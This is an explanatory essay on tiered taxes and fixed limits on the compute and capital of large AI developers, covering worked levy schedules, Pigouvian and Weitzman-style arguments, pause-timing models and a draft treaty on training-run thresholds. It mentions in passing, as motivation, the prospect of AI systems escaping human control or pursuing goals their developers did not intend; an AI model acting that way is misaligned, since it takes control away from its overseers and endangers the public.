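# Tiered levies on the compute and capital of large AI developers

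## What a tiered levy on compute or capital would be

A tiered levy is a charge whose rate rises in steps as the amount being charged grows. Most income taxes work this way, with little or no tax on the first slice of a person's income and a higher rate on each further slice. A tiered levy on artificial intelligence (AI) would charge the companies that build the most capable systems on either their capital or their compute, which is the computing power used to train, run or study those systems. The largest companies would pay the highest rates.

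Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google improve their models largely by scaling, which means training larger models with more compute. People who fear that such models could escape human control, or help someone build a biological weapon, want scaling to go no faster than the work of making the models safe. A levy would make chips cost more to hold or to run, so developers should buy fewer of them and grow more slowly. Ideally it would discourage reckless scaling without leaving developers who put safety first worse off, but that would be difficult for a tax to achieve.

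### Compute and the three meanings of capital

Compute can be measured in machines or in work. The machines are chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), housed by the thousand in data centres. The work is measured in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation, and the total shows how much computing went into a model. A developer uses some of its compute to answer customers' questions and the rest to build better models. The second part, including all experiments and failed runs, is its research compute. If the danger lies in ever more capable models, research compute matters most, but a data centre's electricity meter shows only the total.

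Capital is a looser term than compute. It can mean equipment (chips and the data centres around them), reserves (cash and assets that a company can quickly sell for cash), or equity (the value of the company's shares). Equity depends on what investors expect, so it can double even if the company buys no chips. Senator Bernie Sanders meant equity when he called for the government to acquire a 50% stake in AI companies, as Leddy reported in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*.

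A chip is both compute and equipment, so a levy on AI hardware falls on compute and on one form of capital, but not on reserves or equity.

### What the levy would measure

The tax base is whatever the tax authority measures and charges. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that anyone can pin down a "robot" or a "token" well enough to tax it. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble", he said in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). (A token is the small piece of text, often a word, in which a language model reads and writes.)

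For compute, the main choice is between holdings and use. A charge on holdings depends on what a developer has on a given day, such as the market value of its chips on 31 December. A charge on use depends on what it consumes over a year, in FLOP, hours of chip time or kilowatt-hours. Suppose two developers each own $5bn of identical chips, and one runs them around the clock while the other runs them half the time. They would owe the same under a charge on holdings, but the busier one would owe twice as much under a flat charge on use. A developer that rents all its compute from a cloud company holds no chips, so a charge on holdings would go to the cloud company, which may or may not pass it on in the rent.

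In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) draws a similar line between stock and flow, but by flow he means output (tokens generated, images produced, services sold). He takes the distinction from *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026), which uses it to sort five common proposals. The paper classes taxes on digital services, tokens and the services of robots as consumption taxes, as long as the final customer pays them. It classes taxes on compute and on robots themselves as taxes on productive capital.

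Output is an awkward base for a levy meant to discourage dangerous development, because a developer can spend a year and billions of dollars training a model before the first customer uses it. During that time, a token tax collects nothing on the new model. Faivre and Cen (2026) argue in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey from Carnegie Mellon University, that taxes on tokens and on paid access to models cover the use of AI but miss much of the work of creating it. Taxes on profit have a similar gap. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax in the United States because they make no profit.

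### A worked schedule

Under a hypothetical annual levy on holdings, a developer would pay nothing on its first $1bn of AI hardware, 2% on the part between $1bn and $10bn, and 10% on everything above $10bn. A developer with $5bn of hardware would pay 2% of $4bn, which is $80m. A developer with $50bn would pay $4.18bn, made up of 2% of $9bn ($180m) and 10% of $40bn ($4bn).

| Hardware held | Yearly bill | Average rate | Marginal rate |
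|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | nothing | 0% | 2% |
| $5bn | $80m | 1.6% | 2% |
| $10bn | $180m | 1.8% | 10% |
| $20bn | $1.18bn | 5.9% | 10% |
| $50bn | $4.18bn | 8.4% | 10% |

The average rate is the bill divided by the holding. The marginal rate is the rate on the next dollar of hardware, and it is the one that matters for deciding whether to expand. When the $50bn developer considers buying another $1bn of chips, it weighs what those chips would earn against an extra $100m a year in levy. Its average rate of 8.4% measures the levy's overall burden, which might affect whether it stays in the country but does not affect that purchase.

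Because the levy is charged every year, a developer pays more than it would under a sales tax at the same rate. If chips lose a fifth of their original price each year, the levy on $1bn of new chips in the top band is $100m in the first year, $80m in the second, and so on down to $20m in the fifth. The total is $300m, or 30% of the purchase price.

Under this schedule, the bill never jumps. A developer that grows from $10bn to $10bn and one dollar owes ten cents more. A carelessly drafted statute could instead apply the rate of the highest band reached to the whole holding. The developer would then owe 2% of everything, or $200m, at $10bn, and 10%, or $1bn, after adding one more dollar of hardware. This kind of threshold is called a notch. It gives a company just below the line a strong reason to stay there, but does no more than the tiered version to discourage growth in a company well above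 it.

### Why danger to others might justify a charge

In 1920 the English economist Arthur Pigou supplied the usual argument for taxing a harmful activity. A factory owner who fills the neighbourhood with smoke pays for coal and labour but not for the neighbours' ruined washing and bad lungs, so he makes more smoke than he would if he had to pay for that damage too. Economists call this uncompensated harm an externality, and a corrective (or Pigouvian) tax charges the polluter for it. Ideally the tax rate equals the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to other people.

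The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that an experiment would earn a developer $20m but carries a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster that costs everyone else $30tn. The expected harm, probability multiplied by loss, is $30m. Without a charge, the developer runs the experiment, and the world is $10m worse off on average. With a $30m charge, the developer would not run it, but would still run an experiment worth $40m with the same risk. The charge thus stops only the projects whose expected harm exceeds their value, and no official has to judge the value of each one. The threat of a lawsuit afterwards would not have the same effect, because no company could pay $30tn in damages.

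Faivre and Cen include catastrophic risk in their list of AI's externalities. They argue that firms take the gains from building the most advanced systems, while the danger spreads across society and future generations, and firms do not account for it when deciding on release and scaling. They add that the possibility of disaster does harm even if nothing happens, because people live in fear and spend money to prepare.

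The rate is hard to set. An inspector can measure smoke and estimate what it does to lungs, but nobody can measure the chance that one more training run ends in disaster, and Faivre and Cen call such estimates inherently speculative. Hardware is also only a proxy for danger. Idle chips harm nobody, so a charge on chips corrects harm only to the extent that more chips mean more danger.

### Three purposes and five choices

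Correction is one of three purposes Faivre and Cen identify for taxing AI. A tax can also redistribute some of AI's gains to people AI leaves worse off, such as displaced workers or households near data centres whose electricity bills have risen. The third purpose is to fund oversight, including the inspectors, auditors and test facilities that AI laws rely on but legislatures seldom pay for.

These purposes can conflict. A corrective levy works by getting developers to hold less of the compute or capital it taxes, which leaves less money for inspectors or retraining. If revenue stays large and steady, the levy has probably done little to change developers' behavior.

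According to Faivre and Cen, whoever designs an AI tax has to settle its objective, base, taxpayer, legal instrument and rate. The objective comes first because the other choices follow from it. If the tax is meant to correct a harm, its base should be close to that harm and something the taxpayer can reduce. If it is meant to redistribute money, the base can be wherever money accumulates, such as profits. The taxpayer is whoever the law makes liable, though they may pass the cost on to someone else. The instrument is the legal form, such as an excise (a tax on one particular good or activity), a profits tax or a consumption tax. The rate can be flat or graduated, and the rate of a corrective tax should track the marginal harm.

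The invented schedule is a graduated tax on assets, charged to whoever owns AI hardware and based on its market value, with correction as its objective. Its weak point is how well that base fits the objective, and Faivre and Cen are ambivalent about this. They say that a charge near the start of the supply chain suits irreversible harms that arise in production, and their example is the mere fact that someone is training a large model. This favours a charge on compute, but for the dangers of large models specifically, they suggest taxes on unusually high profits, which they concede do not price any particular harm. They call cut-offs based on training compute brittle because companies would restructure to stay below them.

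### From robots to compute

The popular version of the idea dates from February 2017, when Bill Gates, the founder of Microsoft, proposed in an interview with Quartz that governments tax robots (*The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*). He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax and social security tax on it, and that a robot that takes over the job should be taxed at a similar level. The money would retrain workers for health care, education and other fields that still need people. Gates also welcomed the prospect that the tax would slow the adoption of automation "somewhat" (Morris 2017, *Fortune*). Scholars asked whether tax systems already favour machines over workers, and how governments would fund themselves if wages shrank. The South Korean policy known as the first robot tax worked through a tax credit for investment in automation.

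By 2026 proposals had shifted from taxing robots to taxing computing, for mostly the same reasons. The economist Anton Korinek, in a remark Albrecht quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*, said that a compute tax had been discussed only in "very select circles" half a year earlier but had since become much more mainstream. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, called for a tax on computing power, and the Nobel laureate Simon Johnson called one a sensible way to slow automation. In Congress, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on the energy that data centres use and Representative Greg Casar a tax on tokens, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). A white paper from Senator Ron Wyden for the Senate Finance Committee (2026) cited energy prices, drained resources and upheaval at work as reasons for new taxes on data centres. Opponents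 largely addressed the same concerns. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that automation will create jobs and that governments should help workers adapt.

Only a few proposals aim to slow dangerous development. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, catalogued 34 possible taxes. The aims in his summary include public revenue, fair shares, the costs to communities near data centres, layoffs, speculative investment and concentrated power, but not danger from the systems themselves. Sammet and Wale's *Data Taxation*, which does address that danger, came out of a hackathon on ways to slow progress towards artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people across most kinds of mental work. It proposes taxing the training of any sufficiently large model. Calero (2026), in *How should you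 slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, would combine restrictions on research compute with a deployment tax based on what a system can do. A tax's purpose affects its design, because a tax to protect jobs belongs where firms use AI in place of workers, while one to reduce danger belongs where developers build it.

### Two open questions

A tiered levy depends on how much hardware a developer has, so it may not deter the right conduct. Under the invented schedule, two developers with $50bn of hardware each pay $4.18bn, even if one uses a third of its chips for safety research and the other none. A careless developer with $900m of hardware pays nothing. Those results may be tolerable if danger grows mainly with scale. But if danger depends mostly on how a developer behaves at a given scale, the levy charges for the wrong thing, and might even take money the careful developer would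 have spent on safety.

The other question is whether one charge can cover both compute and capital. A developer with $5bn of chips and $45bn in cash owes $80m under the schedule. It would owe $4.18bn if the law counted cash and chips as a single resource. The larger bill makes sense if the developer can turn its cash into working chips within weeks, because it is then nearly as strong as a rival that has already bought them. It makes much less sense if chips are scarce and data centres take years to build.

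## The case for a charge that rises with research compute

The levy in the worked schedule applied to every chip a developer owned, regardless of use. Calero would charge only research compute and reserve his deployment tax for mass unemployment caused by AI. He is unsure that a slowdown is or ever will be desirable, but wants governments to know how to carry one out. The trigger for a slowdown could be strong evidence of catastrophic risk, or the start of what he calls a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research faster than society can adapt.

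### A limit, a charge below it and a backstop

Each company would face a fixed annual limit on research compute, measured in FLOP. Below the limit, it would pay a convex progressive tax, with the rate on each additional unit rising as total use grows. Small developers would stay under the tax threshold. A second fixed limit would apply to any single training run.

Calero sets no rates, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose one unit is the amount of computing that costs $1bn to rent today, the first five units are untaxed, and the limit is 25 units. From five units to 25, the tax on each additional unit rises linearly from zero to 100% of today's rental price.

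| Research compute in a year | Tax rate on the next unit | Yearly bill |
|---|---|---|
| 5 units | 0% | nothing |
| 10 units | 25% | $625m |
| 15 units | 50% | $2.5bn |
| 20 units | 75% | $5.6bn |
| 25 units (the limit) | 100% | $10bn |

A company that doubles its research compute from 10 units to 20 pays nine times as much tax.

Calero intends the fixed limits to guard against catastrophic misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend), because he thinks those dangers could appear abruptly at some level of capability. The tax is meant to address broader harms to society, which he expects to grow more smoothly. So even this proposal relies mainly on the limits to protect against catastrophe, though he would raise them for companies with approved safety cases.

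The limit on single runs stops a company from using its whole yearly allowance on one enormous model. It also works sooner than a restriction on research, because it constrains the next model. Restricting research slows progress by reducing the number of new methods discovered, and that takes time to show. A company that disguises research as serving customers would also find a huge training run harder to hide than a thousand small experiments.

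*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an economic theory paper, proves that taxing research at a constant rate up to a hard quota is "learning robust", which means roughly that it gives a regulator the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm learns about the technology. The result gives some support to pairing a tax with a limit, but it does not show whether the tax rate should rise with compute.

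### Critical windows and the trouble with short pauses

Calero's main argument for a sustained brake is that preparation does the most good in what he calls a critical window, the range of capabilities just short of a dangerous one. Researchers working on misalignment can do more there than they could earlier, because they can experiment on systems that closely resemble the ones they fear. They can deliberately build models that show the dangerous behaviour, and they can hand part of the work to the AI systems themselves. A month gained inside the window is therefore worth more than a month gained years before it. But thieves may steal a nearly dangerous model and other developers may match it, so Calero warns that lingering in the window without doing useful work could make matters worse.

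This is why he objects to short pauses such as the one proposed in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for six months without training any model more capable than GPT-4. Suppose capability starts at zero and rises by one point a month, and the window runs from 24 points to 36. Without a pause, the world passes through the window between months 24 and 36. If a six-month pause begins at month 18 and progress then resumes at its old speed, the world passes through it between months 30 and 42. Researchers reach the window six months later but still get 12 months in it.

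An overhang makes the result worse. While large training runs are paused, engineers keep designing better chips and researchers keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, the same money buys a bigger run and each run achieves more, which attracts further investment. Suppose progress therefore runs at 1.5 points a month until developers have recovered four of the six lost months. They enter the window at month 28 and leave at month 38, so the pause cuts their time there from 12 months to 10. A slowdown that halved the pace throughout the window would have extended that time to 24 months.

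*Technology Speed Limits* (2026), a theoretical paper on regulating dangerous technologies, also judges the letter's call premature in hindsight, since later models had not done significant harm and scaling had taught people a great deal about AI's benefits and dangers. But Calero accepts that a full pause could be right, for example if harm arrives very suddenly or without warning signs.

Even a long slowdown builds up an overhang, which makes limits harder to enforce. As chips and methods improve, reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper, so more companies and countries can do it, and each has more to gain by breaking the rules. A tax relieves some of this pressure by letting companies expand as compute becomes more valuable to them. Under the invented schedule, a company that values each unit of research compute at $1.25bn stops at 10 units, where rent and tax on the next unit equal that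 value. If better methods raise the value of a unit to $1.5bn, the company expands to 15 units. At $2bn it reaches the limit. Calero acknowledges that the tax therefore slows development less over time, so a government that wanted to hold the pace steady would have to keep raising the rate. He adds that the overhang may grow more slowly under a restriction lasting several years, because weaker demand for chips would slow their improvement.

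### Does waiting for the window pay?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the timing of a pause in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model follows one developer for 18 months, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every mental task. If the developer continues at full speed, the chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%. The 18-month timeline and the 75% risk both come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results illustrate a mechanism rather than estimate the real danger. Gan then adds a 12-month pause in which the developer moves its research compute into safety work. Pausing at the very start cuts the chance of catastrophe to 15%, and no later start gives a lower chance.

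Waiting to pause helps noticeably only when two conditions hold together. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the period, that alone leaves the first day as the best time to pause. If instead half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, the best start is month 2.1, but the gain over pausing immediately is negligible. If both are true, the best start is month 9.2, and the pause then lowers the risk by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start.

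Calero's case depends on those two conditions more than he makes explicit, though he does argue for the first, that better AI makes safety research more productive. Gan's comparison only partly tests his case, because it starts when AI can already automate software engineering, which may be well inside Calero's window. It doesn't cover a pause taken years earlier, like that of 2023, but it does suggest that a government in the window should slow AI development early.

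The overhang is modest in this model. In the main comparison, Gan excludes it by assuming that the developer resumes at its old pace and gives its spare compute to customers. In another version, the pause starts at month 1.5, and the developer afterwards goes back to using half of its compute, now a much larger stock, for research. The chance of catastrophe is then 20%, still far below 75%.

### Why research compute and not something easier to count

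A moratorium on data centres would restrict customers as much as researchers, and would also hold back useful specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's inputs, most AI compute probably goes to users other than the leading developers, so much of the burden would fall on companies that build no advanced models. A token tax would miss models still in training and would apply to weak and powerful models alike, though Calero grants that it would cut companies' revenue and leave them less to invest in research.

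Final training runs are easier to spot than research in general, but they account for a small part of research compute. Calero puts their share at about 10%, though he cautions that this figure rests mainly on Epoch AI's estimate for one company, OpenAI, in 2024. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5bn on research and development compute that year, including roughly $500m on the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The reports drew on documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the figures for part of the year were projections. Epoch AI also had to assume how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over.

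Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, have since used stock-market filings to add two Chinese companies. They put final runs at 22.6% of R&D compute spending for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI. These figures make it safer to call final runs a minority of research, but they don't settle the share Calero needs, because they measure spending and he would count FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. If a dollar spent on final runs bought twice as many operations as a dollar spent on experiments, OpenAI's 9.6% of spending would be about 17.5% of its FLOP. The split may also have changed since 2024, as OpenAI has committed to about $50bn of compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as roughly triple its 2025 budget.

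The size of the final training run can also be a misleading measure of progress. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used around a hundred times more training compute for each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5 broke the pattern. A rule triggered only by larger runs would have missed GPT-5's advance.

Even so, the limit on single runs may deserve to be more than a backstop. Calero himself observes that some methods work only at scale, and that no amount of experiments on models the size of GPT-2 would have produced useful reasoning models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets out an extreme version of this idea, in which better algorithms raise capability only as far as the available training compute allows. In that case, a company with unlimited research but small training runs would soon be unable to improve its models further.

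Other good ideas need little compute, which is a harder problem for a charge on research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations behind two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if researchers had been limited to eight H100 chips, or to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019. These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished work of companies such as OpenAI, so they understate the compute developers used. The compute behind a typical innovation was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. But a tax that starts at billions of dollars would leave most of these experiments untouched, and a company cutting its research would presumably drop the expensive and doubtful projects first.

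### Does harm rise steadily with research compute?

A rising tax fits best when harm rises steadily with the thing taxed. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses the same 18-month scenario, in which the pace of progress is

pace = φ(F) × √(research compute)

Here F is the capability already reached and φ(F) is how productive research is at that level. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. But φ grows tenfold over the period, because better AI does better research, and Gan assumes that three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. A unit of research compute used in month 17 is therefore far more dangerous than one used in month 2, but a tax on yearly totals charges the same for both. The exact numbers are assumptions, but if danger climbs steeply near some level of capability, as Calero believes, the tax rate has to rise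 with capability as well as with the quantity of compute. He wants officials to adjust the rate as evidence comes in, so they have to recognise the dangerous period while they are in it, which he concedes may be difficult.

In the same equation, limiting the amount of research compute delays progress more than limiting its share of the total. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a share rule that would require companies to devote some percentage of their compute to outside customers and some to safety research, and let them use the rest to improve their models. Such a rule allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. With total compute doubling every six months, Gan finds that cutting research from 50% of the total to 25% delays the final milestone only from 18 months to 22.1. Gan does not calculate the effect of a fixed amount, but holding research compute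 at its starting level in the same equation gives about 32 months.

Taxes also let companies keep doing whatever they value most. Calero counts this as an advantage over limits, except when the companies willing to pay most also create the most risk. A software intelligence explosion would be such a case, because research that speeds up all later research is worth almost any tax to the company doing it, and this is the research the policy is meant to slow.

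### An older formula and a moving frontier

Sammet and Wale faced a related problem with the tax on training in *Data Taxation*. They wanted to charge heavily for models like ChatGPT and almost nothing for narrow ones. Their formula taxes the change that a training run makes:

Tax = Φ(P, D_final) − Φ(P, D_initial)

Φ(P, D) = max[f₁(P) × f₂(D) × γ − E, 0]

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), D is the amount of training data in bytes, γ is a price that depends on the type of data, and E is an exemption for small models. Because the formula subtracts the initial state, a developer who trains an existing model further pays only for the addition. In the simplest version, f₁ and f₂ leave their inputs unchanged and E is zero. If γ is set so that the charge is $1bn for a model with 175bn parameters and 45 terabytes of text, the charge for a skin-cancer detector with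 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images is 73 cents. Parameters multiplied by data is a rough guide to training compute, so this is close to a tax on the compute of a single run. It leaves out the experiments around that run, which Calero's extension covers.

Sammet and Wale considered a convex version and saw a danger that also applies to Calero's tax. Suppose officials set a fee of $1tn at the size they consider dangerous, and somebody then finds a way to build an equally dangerous model at half that size. A proportional fee would fall to $500bn, which is still prohibitive, but a steeply convex fee might fall to $1m.

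Such discoveries are routine. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Under the invented schedule, a dangerous project that needs 20 units of research compute would owe $5.6bn. It would owe about $69m if its needs fell threefold in a year, and nothing if they fell sixtyfold. A government would therefore have to keep lowering the amounts of compute at which the schedule's charges apply, just as *The Closing Window* says it would have to keep lowering a threshold on training runs.

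One reader who replied to Sammet and Wale argued instead that the charge should depend on the current state of the art. In the reader's view, the first company to train a model of a new generation adds a great deal of risk by pushing the frontier forward, while later companies that build something similar add less. The reader contrasted this with climate damage, where a thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one. As an illustration, the reader suggested charging developers for any new model with at least 30% as many parameters as the largest existing one, in proportion to how far the model exceeds that threshold.

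A relative threshold would spare small companies and never go out of date. But as the threshold rises with the frontier, models that were once dangerous enough to tax become exempt. Whether that is acceptable depends on the danger. If the fear is that a new system will escape control, the leader's next model matters most. If the fear is that a model will help terrorists make a pathogen, every additional company with such a model adds to the risk, however far ahead the leader is. The leader's growth also cuts everyone else's bill. When the largest model doubles in size, a rival at 50% of the old frontier drops to 25% of the new one and pays nothing.

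### When followers catch up

Limits on individual companies hold back only the companies that reach them. Calero admits that followers would then catch up with the leaders, which he considers worse for some kinds of risk. He also admits that published research could keep the whole field moving even if every leader slowed. He thinks the United States could still act despite competition from China if either the two countries reach an agreement or the American lead grows wide enough for the United States to slow down alone.

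Slowing the leader does slow a follower that depends on it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into its own research, which adds a fixed amount a each month, and diffusion from the leader, which closes a share δ of the remaining gap G. If the leader stops completely, it stays ahead for

ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months

Diffusion fades as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn from the leader. If the leader is six months ahead and diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's early progress, the follower takes around 12 months to catch up. Gan inferred the 80% figure from the AI Futures Project's guesses about the lead and the catch-up time, and nobody has measured it. Denain and Wu looked for related evidence that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders, and found it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

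How much a pause benefits the world depends heavily on when the danger ends. In one version of Gan's model, the first country to reach expert-level AI ends the danger from both countries, perhaps by using its systems for defence. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, then cuts the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%. In the other version, each country remains dangerous until it reaches expert-level AI itself. Even a joint 24-month pause then leaves the chance at 79%, because the follower still goes through the whole dangerous period with weaker safety work.

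Calero's plan also conflicts with Gan's findings on when to slow the leader. Gan finds that if the follower keeps racing, a domestic ceiling on monthly danger and a domestic rule that developers do their research with older models each lower the leader's own risk but raise the world's. Both delay the leader mainly near the end of the race, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Requiring developers to reserve shares of their compute for customers and safety spreads the delay more evenly. Gan does not test a yearly limit on research compute, but such a limit would constrain companies most near the end, because the compute they would otherwise use keeps growing. Concentrating the slowdown in a critical window would have the same drawback.

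A lead that is wide enough when the restrictions begin may also not stay wide enough. Even if both countries pause and the capability gap stays the same, the follower keeps accumulating chips, so it could catch up faster if it secretly restarted. In Gan's scenario, the time it would need falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

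## The case for fixed limits instead of charges

Calero's scheme relies more on its limits than on its tax to prevent catastrophe, because a tax controls compute only indirectly: the government sets a price, and companies decide how much to use. Calero points out that if officials wanted to prevent training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, they would struggle to find the right tax rate. They don't know what such a run is worth to each company, and a rate that stops one developer might barely slow a richer one, whereas a law that forbids the run avoids this problem.

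### When a limit beats a charge

The standard account of the choice between charges and limits is Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A regulator who knew everything could use either, since some charge would lead a company to use exactly the amount a limit would allow. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure what restraint will cost the company. Weitzman gives the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering a price would attract the cheapest planes, but perhaps too few of them, so ordering airlines to fly is better, even if it wastes money.

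His formula for the advantage of a charge over a limit is

Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Weitzman writes about supplying something good, such as clean air, so for AI the quantity is compute withheld. C is what withholding it costs companies, mostly in lost profit, and B is the benefit to everyone else, which is the harm avoided. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how fast the cost of giving up one more unit rises. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. A positive Δ favours the charge and a negative Δ favours the limit. Writing c for C″ and h for −B″, which is how fast marginal harm rises as companies use more compute, gives a simpler form:

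Δ = σ²(c − h) / (2c²)

The charge is better when marginal cost is steeper than marginal harm, and the limit is better when marginal harm is steeper.

In this example there is one company, and a unit is again the compute that costs $1bn to rent. The regulator's best guess is that at 15 units, the next unit is worth $500m to the company after rent and does $500m of harm to others. The regulator can therefore charge $500m a unit or set a limit of 15. Each unit used lowers the value of the next by $100m. The company's true valuation is equally likely to be $300m above or $300m below the guess, so under the charge it will use either 18 units or 12.

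Suppose marginal harm rises gently, by $20m with each extra unit. In billions of dollars, σ² is 0.09, c is 0.1 and h is 0.02, so Δ is 0.36. The charge is better than the fixed limit by $360m a year on average, because the company uses more compute when compute is worth more and the extra harm is small.

Now suppose there is a cliff. The first 15 units do no harm, but going any further causes a disaster. A limit of 15 is right whatever the company's valuation, while a charge of $500m leads to disaster half the time. The regulator could raise the charge to $800m, which holds the company to 15 units even if its valuation is high. But if its valuation is low, it will stop at nine units and forgo $3bn worth of harmless research. And if nobody can say how high the valuation might be, no single rate is safe. (The formula is an approximation for small errors, so it gives no figure for a true cliff,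 but Δ falls without limit as h grows.)

Limits can also be better than charges when harm has no cliff. The formula assumes that the regulator's errors about cost are unrelated to its errors about harm, and Weitzman shows how to correct it when they are related. Suppose better methods make research compute both more valuable and more dangerous. In the gentle example, suppose marginal harm is $300m higher than expected whenever the company's valuation of compute is $300m higher, and $300m lower whenever that valuation is $300m lower. The limit is then better by $540m, because the charge lets the company expand when expansion does the most harm. This argument may be stronger than the one from a cliff, since the same advances plausibly raise both the value and the danger of AI research.

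Weitzman also finds that charges gain an advantage when there are many producers with unrelated costs, because a charge shifts activity to whoever can do it most cheaply. That advantage is smaller when there are only a few AI developers and they use similar chips and methods.

### A rising rate can imitate a limit

Kaplow and Shavell (2002), in *On the Superiority of Corrective Taxes to Quantity Regulation*, object that Weitzman's case for limits holds only if the government must charge one fixed rate. They would set the tax at each quantity equal to the harm at that quantity. In the cliff example, the company would pay nothing on its first 15 units and a prohibitive amount beyond them, so it would stop at 15 however much it valued the units. A fixed limit is an extreme version of a tiered levy, with a rate of zero below the line and an infinite rate above it.

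Weitzman knew that a full schedule could do better than a single price, but set it aside as too complicated. Kaplow and Shavell reply that people already look up their income tax in a table. The government needs to know only the harm to design their tax, but to choose the best limit it must also know the range of possible costs to the company.

When the harm itself is uncertain, Kaplow and Shavell would tax expected harm, which rises gradually even if actual harm would jump at some unknown threshold. Suppose a disaster would cost $30tn and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 10 units and 20. Each unit in that range adds a tenth to the probability of disaster, so its expected harm is $3tn, and a tax at that rate is in effect a ban. If there is only one chance in 10,000 that the range contains a threshold at all, the expected harm is $300m a unit, and a company with valuable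 research should pay the tax and continue. Supporters of limits and supporters of charges may therefore disagree mainly about how likely it is that such a threshold exists in that range.

Kaplow and Shavell's result is simplest to apply to a single company. If harm depends on the total used by several companies, each one's rate must depend on what the others do, which nobody knows until the end of the period. They also think that the cost of cutting pollution is seldom related to the harm it does, because a pollutant's effect on the body has little to do with how easily a factory can reduce it. That argument is weaker for AI, but they argue that even if costs and harm are related, a suitably adjusted schedule of charges would still be better than a fixed limit.

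### Does harm from AI have a cliff?

Calero suggests that misalignment and catastrophic misuse have a cliff because each "either causes catastrophe or not". But an all-or-nothing outcome can become more likely gradually, just as the probability of a car crash rises steadily with speed. A cliff in compute would require the probability of catastrophe to jump at some particular amount, and Calero offers no measurements to show that it does.

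Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who are among the strongest supporters of limits, write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with present methods. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. None of those models caused that kind of catastrophe, so there was apparently no sudden jump in danger at 10²⁴ FLOP with the methods of the time, though there could still be one at a larger scale. They argue for a strict limit because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and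 because going too far might be irreversible.

Even if there is a cliff at some level of capability, better methods keep lowering the compute needed to reach it. At the threefold yearly fall that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in about two years. Progress can also come in bursts. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own.

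For such reasons, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. It approves of the European Union AI Act's use of a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to identify models that need evaluation. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) is more favourable to compute thresholds, calling them perhaps the only workable proxy until governments can evaluate AI systems well. But its defence is strongest for rules such as registration, where a badly placed threshold does little damage. A badly placed threshold for a ban or a steep charge could do a great deal of damage.

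### Limits on training runs and chips

Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty, to be led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Further training of existing models could use at most 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would start below the 2025 frontier. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these thresholds.

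The draft treaty also restricts where chips can be held. Within 120 days, countries would have to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that inspectors monitor. The treaty doesn't limit the total number of chips, so a developer could keep a huge stock under inspection and continue serving customers with existing models. Outside those facilities, a cluster at the limit would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and nearly two years to perform 10²⁴, so the restriction makes the ban on large training runs hard to evade.

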